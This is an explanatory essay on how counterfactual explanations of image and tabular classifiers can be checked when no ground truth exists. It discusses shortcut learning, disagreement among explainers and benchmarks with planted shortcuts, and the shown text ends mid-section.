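# Checking counterfactual explanations when no correct answer is known

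## What a counterfactual explanation is and what it could be checked against

A counterfactual explanation is a version of an input, changed as little as possible, for which a classifier gives a different decision. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, and much of the research concerns neural networks that sort images. Suppose a network has classified a photograph of a face as "not smiling". An algorithm called the counterfactual explainer gradually alters the picture until the network's output switches to "smiling". A person then compares the two pictures. If the corners of the mouth have gone up and nothing else has changed, the network probably uses the mouth. If the mouth is unchanged and a copyright tag in the corner of the picture has turned darker, something is wrong with the network, even if it scores well on its test images.

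The proposal to explain automated decisions this way comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted an explanation that a lender could give a rejected applicant without disclosing how its software works. Their example is a person who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have received it on £45,000. They borrowed from philosophy the idea of the closest possible world, the one reached by the smallest change to the facts that produces the other outcome. The nearest precedent they found in machine learning was a method by Martens and Provost that deleted words from web pages until a filter stopped classifying them as "adult".

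### The search

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write the task as an optimisation problem. With x for the original and x' for the changed version, it reads:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') < 0 \;\text{ and }\; x' \in \mathcal{M}$$

Here f is the classifier's score, which is positive for the class it gave the original input x, so f(x') < 0 means the decision has changed. d measures how far x' is from x. M is the data manifold, the set of inputs that look like real examples. Photographs of faces, for example, are a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels, almost all of which look like static.

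The counterfactual depends heavily on the choice of distance d. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score, and asked what would bring a given student's prediction up to the average. For a student with a grade-point average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, a plain squared distance gave a grade-point average of 8.4 (the scale normally stops at about 4) and an exam score of 20.6. When they scaled each feature by its spread in the data, they got a grade-point average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1 for the same student and network. Both results bring the prediction up to the average, but the first suggests that the student needs better grades and the second that he needs a better exam score, solely because the distance changed.

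The smallest change isn't always the most useful. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues describe a face that already sits on the border between "smiling" and "serious". Faint changes to unrelated pixels would push it across, but a larger, clear change to the mouth alone would be easier to understand.

The requirement that x' stay on the data manifold is meant to exclude adversarial examples. An adversarial example is a tiny, usually meaningless change that flips a classifier's decision without showing any feature the classifier normally relies on. The picture looks the same to a person. Wachter and colleagues describe the smallest such change as "a counterfactual by a different name", and Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, treat the two as formally equivalent, differing only in whether the change means anything to a person. An explainer that only minimises distance will therefore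 tend to return noise. Nobody has a formula for the set of realistic faces, so in practice a generative model (a network trained to produce realistic images) has to stand in for it.

Many recent explainers use a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise from images step by step. One is ACE, from *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023). To change a classifier's output for a face to "smiling", ACE adds a little noise to the picture (5 steps out of a possible 50), cleans it with the diffusion model, and passes the result to the classifier. It computes how far the output is from "smiling", adds a penalty for distance from the original picture, and works backwards through the cleaning steps to find how to change each pixel to lower the total. It makes those changes and repeats the process for 50 rounds. The cleaning removes fine-grained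 noise, so a change helps only if it survives as something visible. Finally, ACE marks the regions that changed most and restores the original everywhere else, including, for example, a hairstyle that changed slightly along the way.

An earlier method by the same group, DiME, adds noise only once and then steers each cleaning step towards the target class (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022, *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*). It has to produce a clean estimate of the picture at every step, because ordinary classifiers give unreliable outputs on noisy images. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that DiME takes around 1,800 steps per counterfactual. If the classifier's prediction doesn't flip, DiME retries with more weight on the classifier's output, and it counts the attempt as a failure after three settings of that weight.

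Staying on the manifold helps, but it doesn't rule out adversarial examples. Bender and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper on explainer design that a classifier's score can also have small irregular dips among realistic images, and a search for the nearest flip is quite likely to fall into one. The resulting image would look natural but be unrepresentative of how the classifier generally behaves.

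### Shortcuts and spurious correlations

The darkened copyright tag is one example of a wider problem, in which classifiers rely on spurious correlations. A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a feature and the label that does not hold outside the data at hand. A classifier takes a shortcut when it uses such a feature instead of the features that define the task. Researchers also call this a Clever Hans strategy, after a horse that appeared to understand spoken questions but was reading the questioners' faces. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) collects cases from the literature: a network that recognised horses by a copyright tag, one that predicted pneumonia from hospital-specific markers on chest X-rays, and others that predicted cancer from staining patterns specific to a laboratory or scanner.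 The validation and test images often contain the same correlation as the training images, so accuracy stays high until someone uses the classifier elsewhere.

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines spurious correlation somewhat more broadly, as any correlation between the label and a feature that is irrelevant to the task. Under this definition, the correlation can exist in nature. Waterbirds appear against water more often than landbirds do, but a landbird photographed over a lake is still a landbird. Other correlations come from how people collected the data, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. The survey adds that if the task were to sort birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the plumage the spurious one. Whether a feature is a shortcut therefore depends partly on what people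 want the classifier to do, which can't be determined from the data alone.

To study shortcuts in a controlled way, researchers often build semi-synthetic data by adding an artificial feature, such as a tag or a dot, to real data, so that they know how the feature relates to the label. In their tests of explainers, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues pasted a copyright-like tag into the corner of celebrity portraits so that it correlated with smiling. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, had used a similar idea for feature attribution methods, which score each part of an input by its importance.

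### What "correct" can mean

Someone who asks whether a counterfactual explanation is correct may be asking whether the changed input flips the decision, whether the change shows what the classifier relies on, or whether the changed feature really determines the label. People easily confuse these questions, and each needs different evidence.

Anyone who can run the classifier can easily check whether a counterfactual flips its decision, by feeding it the changed picture and reading the output. This check needs no ground truth. The property is usually called validity, and the flip rate is the share of attempts that have it. But the flip rate reveals little about the classifier. The ACE paper reports a flip rate of 41% for DiME with its default settings on high-resolution portraits. Raising one weight in DiME's loss function increased the rate to 97% with the same classifier.

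Whether the change shows what the classifier relies on is a question about the trained network, and an answer would need ground truth about the model: which features its output really depends on, whether or not they are the right ones. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, give this a precise form. They divide an input x into components, remove one component S_j, and take the difference in the output as that component's true importance:

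$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

This measurement is straightforward with computer-drawn birds, because one can delete the wings, redraw the bird and run the classifier again. In a photograph, deleting the wings leaves a hole that has to be filled, and the filling may itself affect the output. A flip can't replace this measurement, because an explainer usually changes several things at once and the flip alone doesn't show which of them caused it.

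Checking whether the changed feature determines the label requires ground truth about the data, i.e. which features determine the label in the process that produced the data. This doesn't depend on the classifier. For example, a pathologist can say what separates one kind of cell structure from another without using a neural network.

Knowing one kind of ground truth does not establish the other. *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that a network can be right on every example in a dataset without having learned the rule that produced the labels, because some other association in the data may predict them equally well. With semi-synthetic data, too, the researcher who pasted in the tag knows how it relates to the label but must still check whether the trained network learned that relationship.

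The inference fails in the other direction for a reason Wachter and colleagues noted in 2017. In their account, a counterfactual explains a belief by naming something without which the person would not hold it. They add that these statements concern beliefs "which need not reflect reality", and mention someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. "You would not trust him if he were a Leo" may then accurately explain the trust, but it does not help anyone judge who is trustworthy.

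There is a similar dispute in feature attribution. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compared two ways of computing Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its input features. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes the first as staying true to the model by querying it on any combination of features, including combinations that never occur. The second is meant to stay true to the data by filling in missing features with values that are plausible given the rest. Chen and colleagues concluded that the choice depends on the application, and different choices did better in their two real examples, credit risk and biological discovery. The same seems true of counterfactuals. An auditor who wants to know whether a classifier uses a shortcut needs an explanation that is true to the model, even though a correct explanation will look stranger when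 the model is worse.

### The trouble with "true" and "false" counterfactuals

One line of work uses terms that can cause confusion on this point. In *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023) studied a classifier for ovarian follicles in rat tissue. Primordial follicles have a single ring of granulosa cells, and growing follicles have several. In one counterfactual, the explainer turned a growing follicle into a primordial one by removing granulosa cells, which the paper calls a true counterfactual. In another, it made a primordial follicle bigger without adding cells. This is a false counterfactual, because the classifier's decision changed to "growing" but the follicle's real class stayed the same.

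The terms suit the method's purpose, which is to repair the classifier. A "teacher" inspects each pair of images, and the false counterfactuals go into the training data under their original label so that the classifier unlearns the shortcut. The teacher may be a human expert or an oracle model, which is a separate model trained to identify an image's attributes. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) presents a later version, in which a counterfactual counts as true if the oracle's label for the changed image matches the classifier's. This tests the label, not whether the explanation describes the classifier accurately. A false counterfactual can still be informative about the classifier, as the enlarged follicle was when it pointed to the classifier's reliance on size.

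Suppose that a smile classifier responds only to the copyright tag and ignores the mouth. The two senses of "correct" then come apart like this:

| What the explainer changed | Does the decision flip? | Name in this line of work | As an account of the classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The tag only | Yes | False | Accurate |
| The tag and the mouth | Yes | True | Misleading: the mouth did nothing |
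| Faint, scattered pixels | Yes | False | Uninformative: an adversarial example |
| The mouth only | No | Not a counterfactual | – |

The second row is probably the most dangerous in practice. The picture shows a person who has started to smile, which looks like a sensible change, so a human teacher would approve it without noticing the classifier's shortcut.

ACE gives a real example of the first row. Its counterfactuals for a smile classifier raised the cheekbones and reddened the cheeks, so Jeanneret and colleagues tested these features in the real world. The classifier labelled a person with high cheekbones as smiling when the person was not, and red make-up on the cheeks increased its confidence. This demonstration doesn't give an error rate, but it is decent evidence that the explanation was right about the classifier, even though it was clearly wrong about smiling.

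*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) still sorts counterfactuals into true and false by whether the causal feature changed. It also lets one kind of teacher answer "out of distribution", which puts pictures that no longer look like real data in a separate category. This option doesn't help with the second row of the table, where the picture looks real and the class has changed.

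## Why real data supply no correct answer

Someone checking a counterfactual explanation of a real photograph has no correct answer to compare it with. Bender and colleagues note that ground-truth explanations are rarely available. There are four independent reasons for this.

### No matching image and no full description

The most direct check would be to compare the explanation with a second photograph that differs from the first in only one feature. For the smile classifier, this would show the same person at the same moment in the same light, with a different mouth. Nobody has such a photograph, because one taken a second later also differs in pose and shadows. A real smile also lifts the cheeks and narrows the eyes, so it isn't clear what changing "only the mouth" would mean.

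Medical images have the same gap. Bender and colleagues trained a classifier on tissue images in which all malignant samples came from one hospital and all benign samples from another. To check whether the classifier recognises the hospital instead of the disease, one would want to see how the same piece of tissue would look if the other hospital had prepared and scanned it. The dataset contains no such paired images.

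Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras (2026), in *Counter-DECEIVR*, run into this problem with deepfake detectors, which are classifiers that try to tell manipulated pictures from genuine ones. In causal theory, a counterfactual question asks for

$$P(Y_{X=x'} = y \mid E = e)$$

i.e. the probability that the outcome Y would have been y if X had been x', given the evidence e that people actually observed. Ntrougkas and colleagues point out that for a classifier nobody can intervene on the process that produced the data, and that there is no known causal graph (a diagram of what influences what). They therefore replace the causal question with a search of the kind described earlier. What comes out is a picture that a generative model produced, possibly with features of the generator's own, and not a record of what the camera would have seen.

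Researchers often fall back on labels. CelebA, a widely used set of celebrity portraits, labels each picture with 40 attributes, such as "smiling" and "blond", so researchers can at least count which attributes a counterfactual changed. In *Explaining Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2023), Velazquez, Rodriguez and colleagues object that these attributes don't fully describe the images and that some, such as "Attractive", are subjective. A change that corresponds to no attribute may not show up in the count. In one of Bender and colleagues' examples, their explainer SCE ("smooth counterfactual explorer") made a face less "smiling" by outlining it in black without changing the smile, and few people would think to include such an outline in a list of facial attributes. Bender and colleagues' oracle model for the tissue images had only two outputs, the type of tissue and the hospital, so it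 could not identify a change in anything else.

Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, describes face classifiers that used an odd shortcut, consistently classifying people wearing neckties as not smiling. Anyone who suspects this shortcut can label the neckties and count the errors. A shortcut is harder to check when it relies on a feature that nobody has thought to label.

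### The network is the unknown

Even a complete description of every image wouldn't show what the trained network relies on, and people use explanations because they don't know this. Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024) note in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* that if a model is a black box, then by definition nobody knows the logic behind its decisions. An auditor who already had a reliable list of the features a network uses could check an explanation against it, but would have much less need for the explanation. Getting the list from the network's internals is unrealistic because, as Wachter and colleagues noted, these can consist of millions of interdependent variables.

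Asking people which explanation looks right does not establish which one is correct. Stefanowski reports a survey about a network that had learned to recognise ten kinds of animal. For each photograph, the 148 respondents saw up to six explanations, which were highlighted regions rather than counterfactuals, and picked up to two as the best. They also said which parts of the animal ought to matter. For some animals the two answers correlated strongly. For example, people who expected stripes to matter for tigers and zebras tended to prefer the method associated with stripes. The network may have used the stripes, but respondents could have given the same answers about a network that used the grass behind the zebra, because they were comparing the explanations with their own idea of a zebra.

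Stefanowski also complains that too few benchmark datasets have annotated ground truth for explanations. More annotation would help only if the annotators knew what the network uses, and knowing what defines the class isn't enough to establish that.

### Several answers can be right at once

Even full knowledge of the network might not yield one correct counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues already allowed for several per decision and thought that a varied set would often be more helpful than the closest one. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) says that the number of counterfactuals may grow exponentially with the number of features, but argues that this needn't be a problem if they can be ranked by relevance. By contrast, *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that a single method can produce many counterfactuals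 with no principled way to choose among them, which matters when the people giving and receiving the explanation have opposed interests.

An invented classifier, small enough to work through by hand, shows how the choice can go wrong. It looks at pictures of a small square on a plain background and computes

$$f = 0.2\,s + 0.8\,b - 0.5$$

where s is the brightness of the square and b that of the background, both between 0 and 1. A positive score means "bright". The picture to be explained has s = b = 0.6, so its score is 0.12 + 0.48 − 0.5 = +0.10.

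The score has to fall by just over 0.10 to flip the decision. Darkening the background by just over 0.125 does this, because 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.10. Darkening the square by just over 0.5 also does it, because 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Both changed pictures are valid counterfactuals.

Suppose that the square fills 1/16 of the pixels and that the explainer chooses the smaller average change per pixel. Flipping the decision through the background takes an average change of 0.125 × 15/16, or about 0.117. Flipping it through the square takes 0.5 × 1/16, or about 0.031. The "minimal" explanation therefore darkens only the square, although the background has four times the weight in the formula. More generally, a feature with weight w that covers a share a of the picture requires an average change of 0.10 × a/w, so this measure favours small features. As long as either feature can flip the decision by itself,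 the explainer chooses the square unless the background has more than fifteen times its weight.

Other measures give other answers:

| How the explainer measures the change | Background only | Square only | Smaller change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average change per pixel | 0.117 | 0.031 | Square |
| Root-mean-square change per pixel | 0.121 | 0.125 | Background, barely |
| Change in the brightness value itself | 0.125 | 0.5 | Background |
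| Number of features changed | 1 | 1 | Tie |

If the explainer minimises the root-mean-square change and may alter both features, the best solution darkens the square by about 0.24 and the background by about 0.065. Most people would probably still notice the square first.

It is true that darkening the square flips the decision. The mistake is to conclude that the classifier relies mainly on the square, and this mistake is visible only because the formula is known. With a trained network, an observer would see a darker square, a flipped decision and a small distance, and would have no reason to suspect the background. If the square's brightness happened to define the task, the explanation would even look reassuring. (Bender and colleagues built a dataset called Square around a similar situation.)

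The same thing can happen with a loan decision. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rejected woman of 30 with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. One counterfactual raises her income to €28,000 and changes her gender to male. Another raises her income to €26,000, gives her a permanent job and makes her a year older. The first changes two features and the second three, so an explainer that counts features returns the first, which reveals the role of gender. On a standard scaled distance the second is closer (1.025 against 1.044), so an explainer that uses this distance returns an explanation that doesn't mention gender. A lender who has seen both can then choose the measure that *selects* the explanation it prefers.

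A stricter definition of "counterfactual explanation" would not settle the matter, because no explainer can have every property one could reasonably demand. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, list nine such properties and prove that some combinations are impossible. For example, an explainer cannot meet all four of these requirements: always return an answer, never return an empty one, give the same explanations for all inputs with the same decision, and build each explanation only from values present in the input. Two inputs with the same decision may have no values in common, so no non-empty explanation could be part of both.

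The combinations that remain possible lead to five types of counterfactual, which can disagree about the same decision. In Amgoud and Cooper's toy example, a classifier suggests an outing based on the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, it suggests the cinema. If the friend liked skiing instead, it would suggest the mountain, so "skiing" is a counterfactual in the usual sense. But if the friend liked climbing, it would still suggest the cinema. A definition that counts a part of the input only if *every* change to it would change the decision therefore returns nothing here, even though the classifier's formula is completely known.

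However, a shared definition would probably remove only part of the problem. Amgoud and Cooper find that nearly all existing explainers belong to the same one of their five types, and those explainers still disagree a lot.

### How much explainers disagree

Brughmans and colleagues made the largest measurement. They trained a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) and a neural network on each of 40 tabular datasets, and drew 200 test cases per dataset. They explained both models' predictions for every case with ten counterfactual algorithms and two non-counterfactual methods, producing 192,000 explanations.

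In one of their cases, the classifier predicted that a 26-year-old woman would earn less than $50,000 a year. Two variants of an algorithm called NICE changed only her capital gains, from zero to $8,614. DiCE, another widely used algorithm, raised her capital gains to $28,533 and her age to 50. GeCo made her 17, married, Black and a native of Hong Kong. SEDC's counterfactual was a never-married man with a master's degree whose family relationship was listed as "wife". One algorithm found no counterfactual. By choosing among the others, a person could exclude any of the 14 features from the explanation, or include any except capital losses.

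Averaged over all datasets, a user who could choose among the ten algorithms could keep 99.6% of features out of the explanation. This is less serious than it sounds, because one variant of NICE changed only 15.7% of the features on average for the random forests, and so left out 84% by itself. The share of features that appeared in at least one explanation is more informative. It was 62.1% for the random forests and 63.3% for the neural networks. Algorithms that change many features raise this share, and GeCo typically altered about 74% of all features. But when Brughmans and colleagues looked only at the four algorithms that try to stay close to the original, the share was still 37.4% for the random forests and 35.6% for the neural networks.

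Comparing pairs of algorithms avoids some of this difficulty. DiCE and one version of NICE both minimise distance, yet for the random forests, more than half of the features they changed were changed by only one of them. By contrast, two algorithms that both return a nearby real example from the training data differed in less than 5% of the features they changed. They agreed because they search in nearly the same way, so their agreement is weak evidence that either has found what most influences the classifier.

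The choice of classifier had little effect on the amount of disagreement. The share of features that appeared in at least one explanation varied greatly between datasets but was almost the same for the random forest and the neural network, with a correlation above 99%.

A single case can look more extreme than the average. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) shows one applicant from an Australian credit dataset for whom switching between ten algorithms could bring every feature into the explanation. In Brughmans and colleagues' sample from the dataset they list as "australian", an average of about 65% of features could be included.

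Even a single algorithm can give different explanations when its random seed changes. Hinns and colleagues used a version of DiCE that replaces one randomly chosen feature with a value from the training data, then two features, and so on, until the decision flips. They varied the random seed 50 times for the model and 50 times for the explainer, and did each run both with all features allowed and with sensitive ones such as sex excluded. Each run explained the same 500 people from a census dataset. In 25 of the 100 paired runs, the explainer needed fewer changes on average when the sensitive features were excluded, although one would expect it to need more. An auditor who treated unusually long explanations as a sign that someone was hiding a feature would therefore often be misled by chance. Changing the explainer's seed also had a larger effect than changing the model's.

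These results all concern tables with at most 168 columns. There is less evidence for images, but it supports the same conclusion. For the tissue classifier, Bender and colleagues measured how often four explainers changed the visually larger of the two competing features, relative to how often that feature really dominated. The figure was 2.1% for DiME, 12.8% for ACE, 64.5% for FastDiME and 64.8% for SCE. All four were applied to the same network, so someone who had used only DiME would have understood it very differently from someone who had used only SCE. The comparison was possible because Bender and colleagues had chosen the images to create a known correlation and had trained an oracle on data without it, which an auditor of an ordinary classifier can't usually do.

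Real data supply no correct answer for other kinds of explanation either. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 21 of 25 practitioners said they had often seen explanation methods, mostly ones that score features by importance, disagree about the same prediction.

One response is to pool candidates from several explainers, as Stefanowski and his co-authors did with nine explainers on four datasets in *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* (2024). They discard every candidate that another one beats across criteria such as closeness and plausibility, then pick a compromise from the rest. This is a sensible way to choose an explanation for a loan applicant, but it doesn't show which candidate best describes the classifier. In the example of the square and the background, the outcome would again depend on which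 distance the criteria used.

### The flip is still a fact

Such disagreement doesn't mean that any of the explanations is false. Brughmans and colleagues point out that a counterfactual is always "correct" in the sense that the class changes, and Stefanowski names validity as the one property that everyone can agree to check. If a classifier gives different decisions for two inputs, its output must depend on at least one of the differences between them. This holds whatever the explainer was minimising and whether or not the changed picture looks realistic. In the invented example, the two flips show that the classifier responds to both the square and the background. They don't show how much weight each feature has, or whether something the explainer never changed matters more.

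A failed search is much weaker evidence, because the failure may come from the explainer, as it did with DiME's default settings. On Bender and colleagues' hair-colour classifier, ACE found a flip for only 51% of the portraits it tried, while DiME found one for 92% and SCE for 91%.

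## The case for testing on data with a built-in answer

Real photographs don't come with a correct answer, so some researchers plant a shortcut in the images, train a classifier on them, and check whether an explainer finds the shortcut. The main argument for such tests is that they can show that an explainer has failed, which tests on real data cannot do as clearly. An explainer has failed if it shows a broader smile for a classifier that responds only to a copyright tag. If it shows the same smile for an ordinary face classifier, nobody can tell whether it has overlooked a shortcut, because nobody knows whether the classifier uses one. There is also little reason to expect an explainer that overlooks a large, simple shortcut planted by its testers to find a subtle one that nobody has thought of.

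### How researchers build the tests

Velazquez and colleagues avoided the gaps in CelebA's labels by building a benchmark, *Bex*, from computer-generated images of black and white characters. A program draws each character from a list of attributes, such as font, rotation and scale, that completely describes the original image. The user chooses whether 6 or 10 attributes carry a planted correlation and whether its level is 0.5 or 0.95, which gives four settings.

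The benchmark comes with six explainers and a seventh that has an unfair advantage, access to the causal and correlated attributes. The seventh is useful for checking the scoring, because a measure that ranked it below the others would probably be flawed.

Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, added a black dot, nine pixels in radius, to the centre of some real chest X-rays. They say the dot appears in 90% of the images of patients with pneumonia, but by their own image counts it appears in 5,413 of 6,939, or 78%. It also appears in 883 of the 8,851 images of healthy patients, or 10%. On these counts, a classifier that looked only for the dot would classify about 84.7% of the images correctly.

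They trained two classifiers on these images. They trained the first in the standard way, minimising the average error over all images. For the second they used Group-DRO, which treats the four combinations of disease and dot as separate groups so that the small groups also count. They then trained an image generator to produce counterfactuals for each classifier. The standard classifier's counterfactuals mainly changed the dot. For example, one healthy patient's X-ray became "sick" by getting a larger dot. The Group-DRO classifier's counterfactuals changed the brightness of the lungs, where pneumonia shows.

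To put a number on this, Kumar and colleagues trained a separate network d to detect the dot, and measured how much its output changed between the original x and the counterfactual x':

$$\text{SCLS} = |d(x) - d(x')|$$

The name stands for "spurious correlation latching score". The score averaged 0.80 for the standard classifier and 0.12 for the Group-DRO classifier. The usual measures were similar for both. Similarity to the original image was 98.0 and 98.4 out of 100, and the average change in the classifier's output was 0.91 and 0.96. This is good evidence for the position, because someone with only the usual measures would have rated the two sets of counterfactuals almost equally, although one set was about a dot and the other about lungs.

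Bender and colleagues used three datasets with different degrees of artificiality:

- **Square** is entirely synthetic. Each image shows a small square on a plain background, and four numbers describe it completely: the brightness of the square, the brightness of the background, and the square's horizontal and vertical position. The label depends on whether the square's brightness exceeds 0.5. The planted shortcut is whether the background's brightness exceeds 0.5. The background is easier to learn because it covers more pixels and doesn't move around.
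- **The tagged faces** are the CelebA portraits with the pasted-in copyright tag. The tag looks much the same each time and hardly moves, so a network can pick it up easily. Bender and colleagues know exactly which pixels belong to it.
- **Camelyon17** is the source of the tissue images in which hospital and diagnosis coincide. Nobody pasted anything into these pictures, so the shortcut is a real difference between hospitals and only its link with the diagnosis is artificial.

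*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* also uses Square and Camelyon17. In its version of Square, the background agrees with the label in 98% of the training images, and the other 2% are counterexamples. In its version of Camelyon17, the agreement is 100%, so the training data contain no counterexamples.

### What the comparison measures

Bender and colleagues compared four explainers on these datasets: ACE, DiME, FastDiME (a faster relative of DiME), and their own method, SCE. Before searching, SCE trains a second network to imitate the classifier while responding more smoothly to changes in the input. It uses this second network to decide how to change the picture, and stops when the original classifier changes its prediction. The smoother network is meant to have fewer of the small irregular dips where a search can get stuck.

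Since a flip can come from such a dip, the comparison includes two measures of whether the explanation follows what the classifier mainly responds to. The first is the non-adversarial rate:

$$\text{NA} = \frac{N_{\text{flipped in both}}}{N_{\text{flipped}}}$$

To compute it, Bender and colleagues train another imitation of the classifier from a different random starting point and count how many of the changes that flipped the original's prediction also flip the imitation's. A change that works only because of a quirk in the original's weights should fail on the imitation.

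The second is the dominant rate:

$$\text{DR} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}}}{R_{\text{true}}}$$

Two features compete in each dataset. R_true is how often the dominant feature really dominates the other, and R_actual is how often the dominant feature changes in the counterfactuals. Both include only successful flips. The dominant rate is R_actual divided by R_true. If the background dominated in 90% of cases but an explainer changed it in only 45%, the dominant rate would be 50%. The rate exceeds 100% when an explainer changes the dominant feature more often than it really dominates.

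These are the results for one network architecture, ResNet-18, in percent:

| Explainer | Square: flips | Square: dominant rate | Tagged faces: flips | Tagged faces: dominant rate | Camelyon17: flips | Camelyon17: dominant rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACE | 3.4 | 36.7 | 34.0 | 70.0 | 56.5 | 12.8 |
| DiME | 31.9 | 0.0 | 88.5 | 74.7 | 93.0 | 2.1 |
| FastDiME | 24.0 | 7.4 | 57.5 | 86.6 | 77.5 | 64.5 |
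| SCE | 100.0 | 103.9 | 94.0 | 81.7 | 53.0 | 64.8 |

On Square, SCE flipped the decision every time, while the others failed on at least two thirds of the images. DiME's successful flips never changed the background, so a person relying on DiME would have concluded that the classifier was using the square, as intended. ACE's dominant rate means little because it comes from only about one attempt in 29.

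On the tagged faces, SCE still has the most flips, but FastDiME has the highest dominant rate. The dominant rate is hardest to interpret on this dataset because Bender and colleagues give a large area in the picture as an example of what makes a feature dominant, but the tag is small and easy to learn. On Camelyon17, SCE drops from first to last in flips and leads FastDiME in dominant rate by only 0.3 points. DiME has by far the most flips there but almost never changes the dominant feature, so choosing an explainer by flip rate would have meant picking the worst of the four at revealing the hospital.

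The ranking also depends on the network. When Bender and colleagues repeated the tagged-face test with a vision transformer, a different kind of image network, ACE's dominant rate rose from 70% to 100%, the same as SCE's. FastDiME fell from first to third, with 91.7%.

One can combine the first two measures by multiplying the flip rate by the non-adversarial rate, which gives the share of all attempts whose flip also holds on the imitation:

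| Explainer | Square | Tagged faces | Camelyon17 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACE | 3.4% | 19.0% | 16.5% |
| DiME | 9.1% | 11.0% | 41.5% |
| FastDiME | 8.8% | 8.5% | 46.5% |
| SCE | 96.1% | 94.0% | 53.0% |

By this count SCE comes first on all three datasets, though only narrowly on Camelyon17. However, the non-adversarial rate probably favours SCE, because SCE searches for changes that affect the output of an imitation of the classifier, and the rate measures whether those changes also affect another imitation of the same classifier. ACE, DiME and FastDiME don't use an imitation in their search. Bender and colleagues may well be right that flips that carry over to an imitation are more representative of the classifier, but the measure isn't neutral between the methods, and they chose both the measure and the datasets. A comparison run by people with no explainer of their own in it would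 be more convincing.

The tests on Square are more persuasive where Bender and colleagues switch off one part of SCE at a time, because they aren't comparing it with a rival method. Without the smoothing, SCE flips only 2% of the images, close to ACE's 3.4%. So a low flip rate on Square seems to reflect mostly how hard it is to search a classifier whose output is nearly flat in many places, and is weaker evidence that a method misses shortcuts.

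Another of these tests had a surprising result. Bender and colleagues designed Square partly to catch explainers that prefer small features, as a method might if it tries to change as little of the picture as possible. But when they removed the parts of SCE that keep the changes small, the dominant rate fell from 103.9% to 25.8%. Keeping the changes small was helping SCE find the large feature, which nobody could have noticed without a built-in answer.

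### Planting a shortcut doesn't make the network take it

All of this assumes that the classifier uses the planted shortcut. Planting the shortcut ensures only that it is in the data. The classifier may not use it, and an explanation should reflect what the classifier uses.

If an explanation disagrees with the planted answer, the explainer may have failed, or the network may have learned something else and the explainer may have reported it correctly. Akhavan Rahnama (2023) calls this ambiguity the blame problem in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*. The paper is about feature attribution, but the argument applies equally to counterfactuals.

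He gives an example from a benchmark in which the data form separate clusters and the benchmark specifies which features matter for each. For one cluster, it lists the horizontal feature as irrelevant, but the network trained on these data uses that feature to separate the cluster from its nearest neighbour. An explainer that correctly identified this feature would therefore score lower on the benchmark.

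On Square, knowing how strongly the background correlates with the label is not enough to determine which feature a network uses. If the two agree in 98% of the training images, a network that uses only the background gets 98% of them right, and a network that uses only the square gets 100%. Training might produce either, or a mixture. When the agreement is 100%, as on Camelyon17, the two strategies are equally accurate on the training data, so even a perfect score there would not show which one the network uses.

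With planted features, though, it is fairly easy to find out by showing the network images in which the two features disagree. The invented classifier from before was f = 0.2s + 0.8b − 0.5. A fully bright square on a black background scores 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and a black square on a fully bright background scores 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3, so both decisions follow the background. This test requires only the two pictures and the classifier's output, not the formula. The R_true in the dominant rate serves the same purpose. It compares the explainer with how often a feature really dominates, so an explainer doesn't lose marks for ignoring a shortcut that the network ignores too.

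Kumar and colleagues' accuracy figures provide a check of this kind. They tested both classifiers separately on sick patients without the dot and healthy patients with it. The standard classifier did worse than the Group-DRO classifier on these two groups, but the classifiers performed similarly on the other patients. This suggests that the standard classifier relied more on the dot, and the evidence doesn't depend on any explanation.

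Their SCLS score would be hard to interpret without this check. A low score could mean that the classifier ignores the dot, which is how Kumar and colleagues read it, or that the classifier uses the dot but the image generator failed to change it. The accuracy figures make the first reading much more plausible here, but the score alone would leave the blame problem unsolved.

There are more thorough solutions, all from work on feature attribution:

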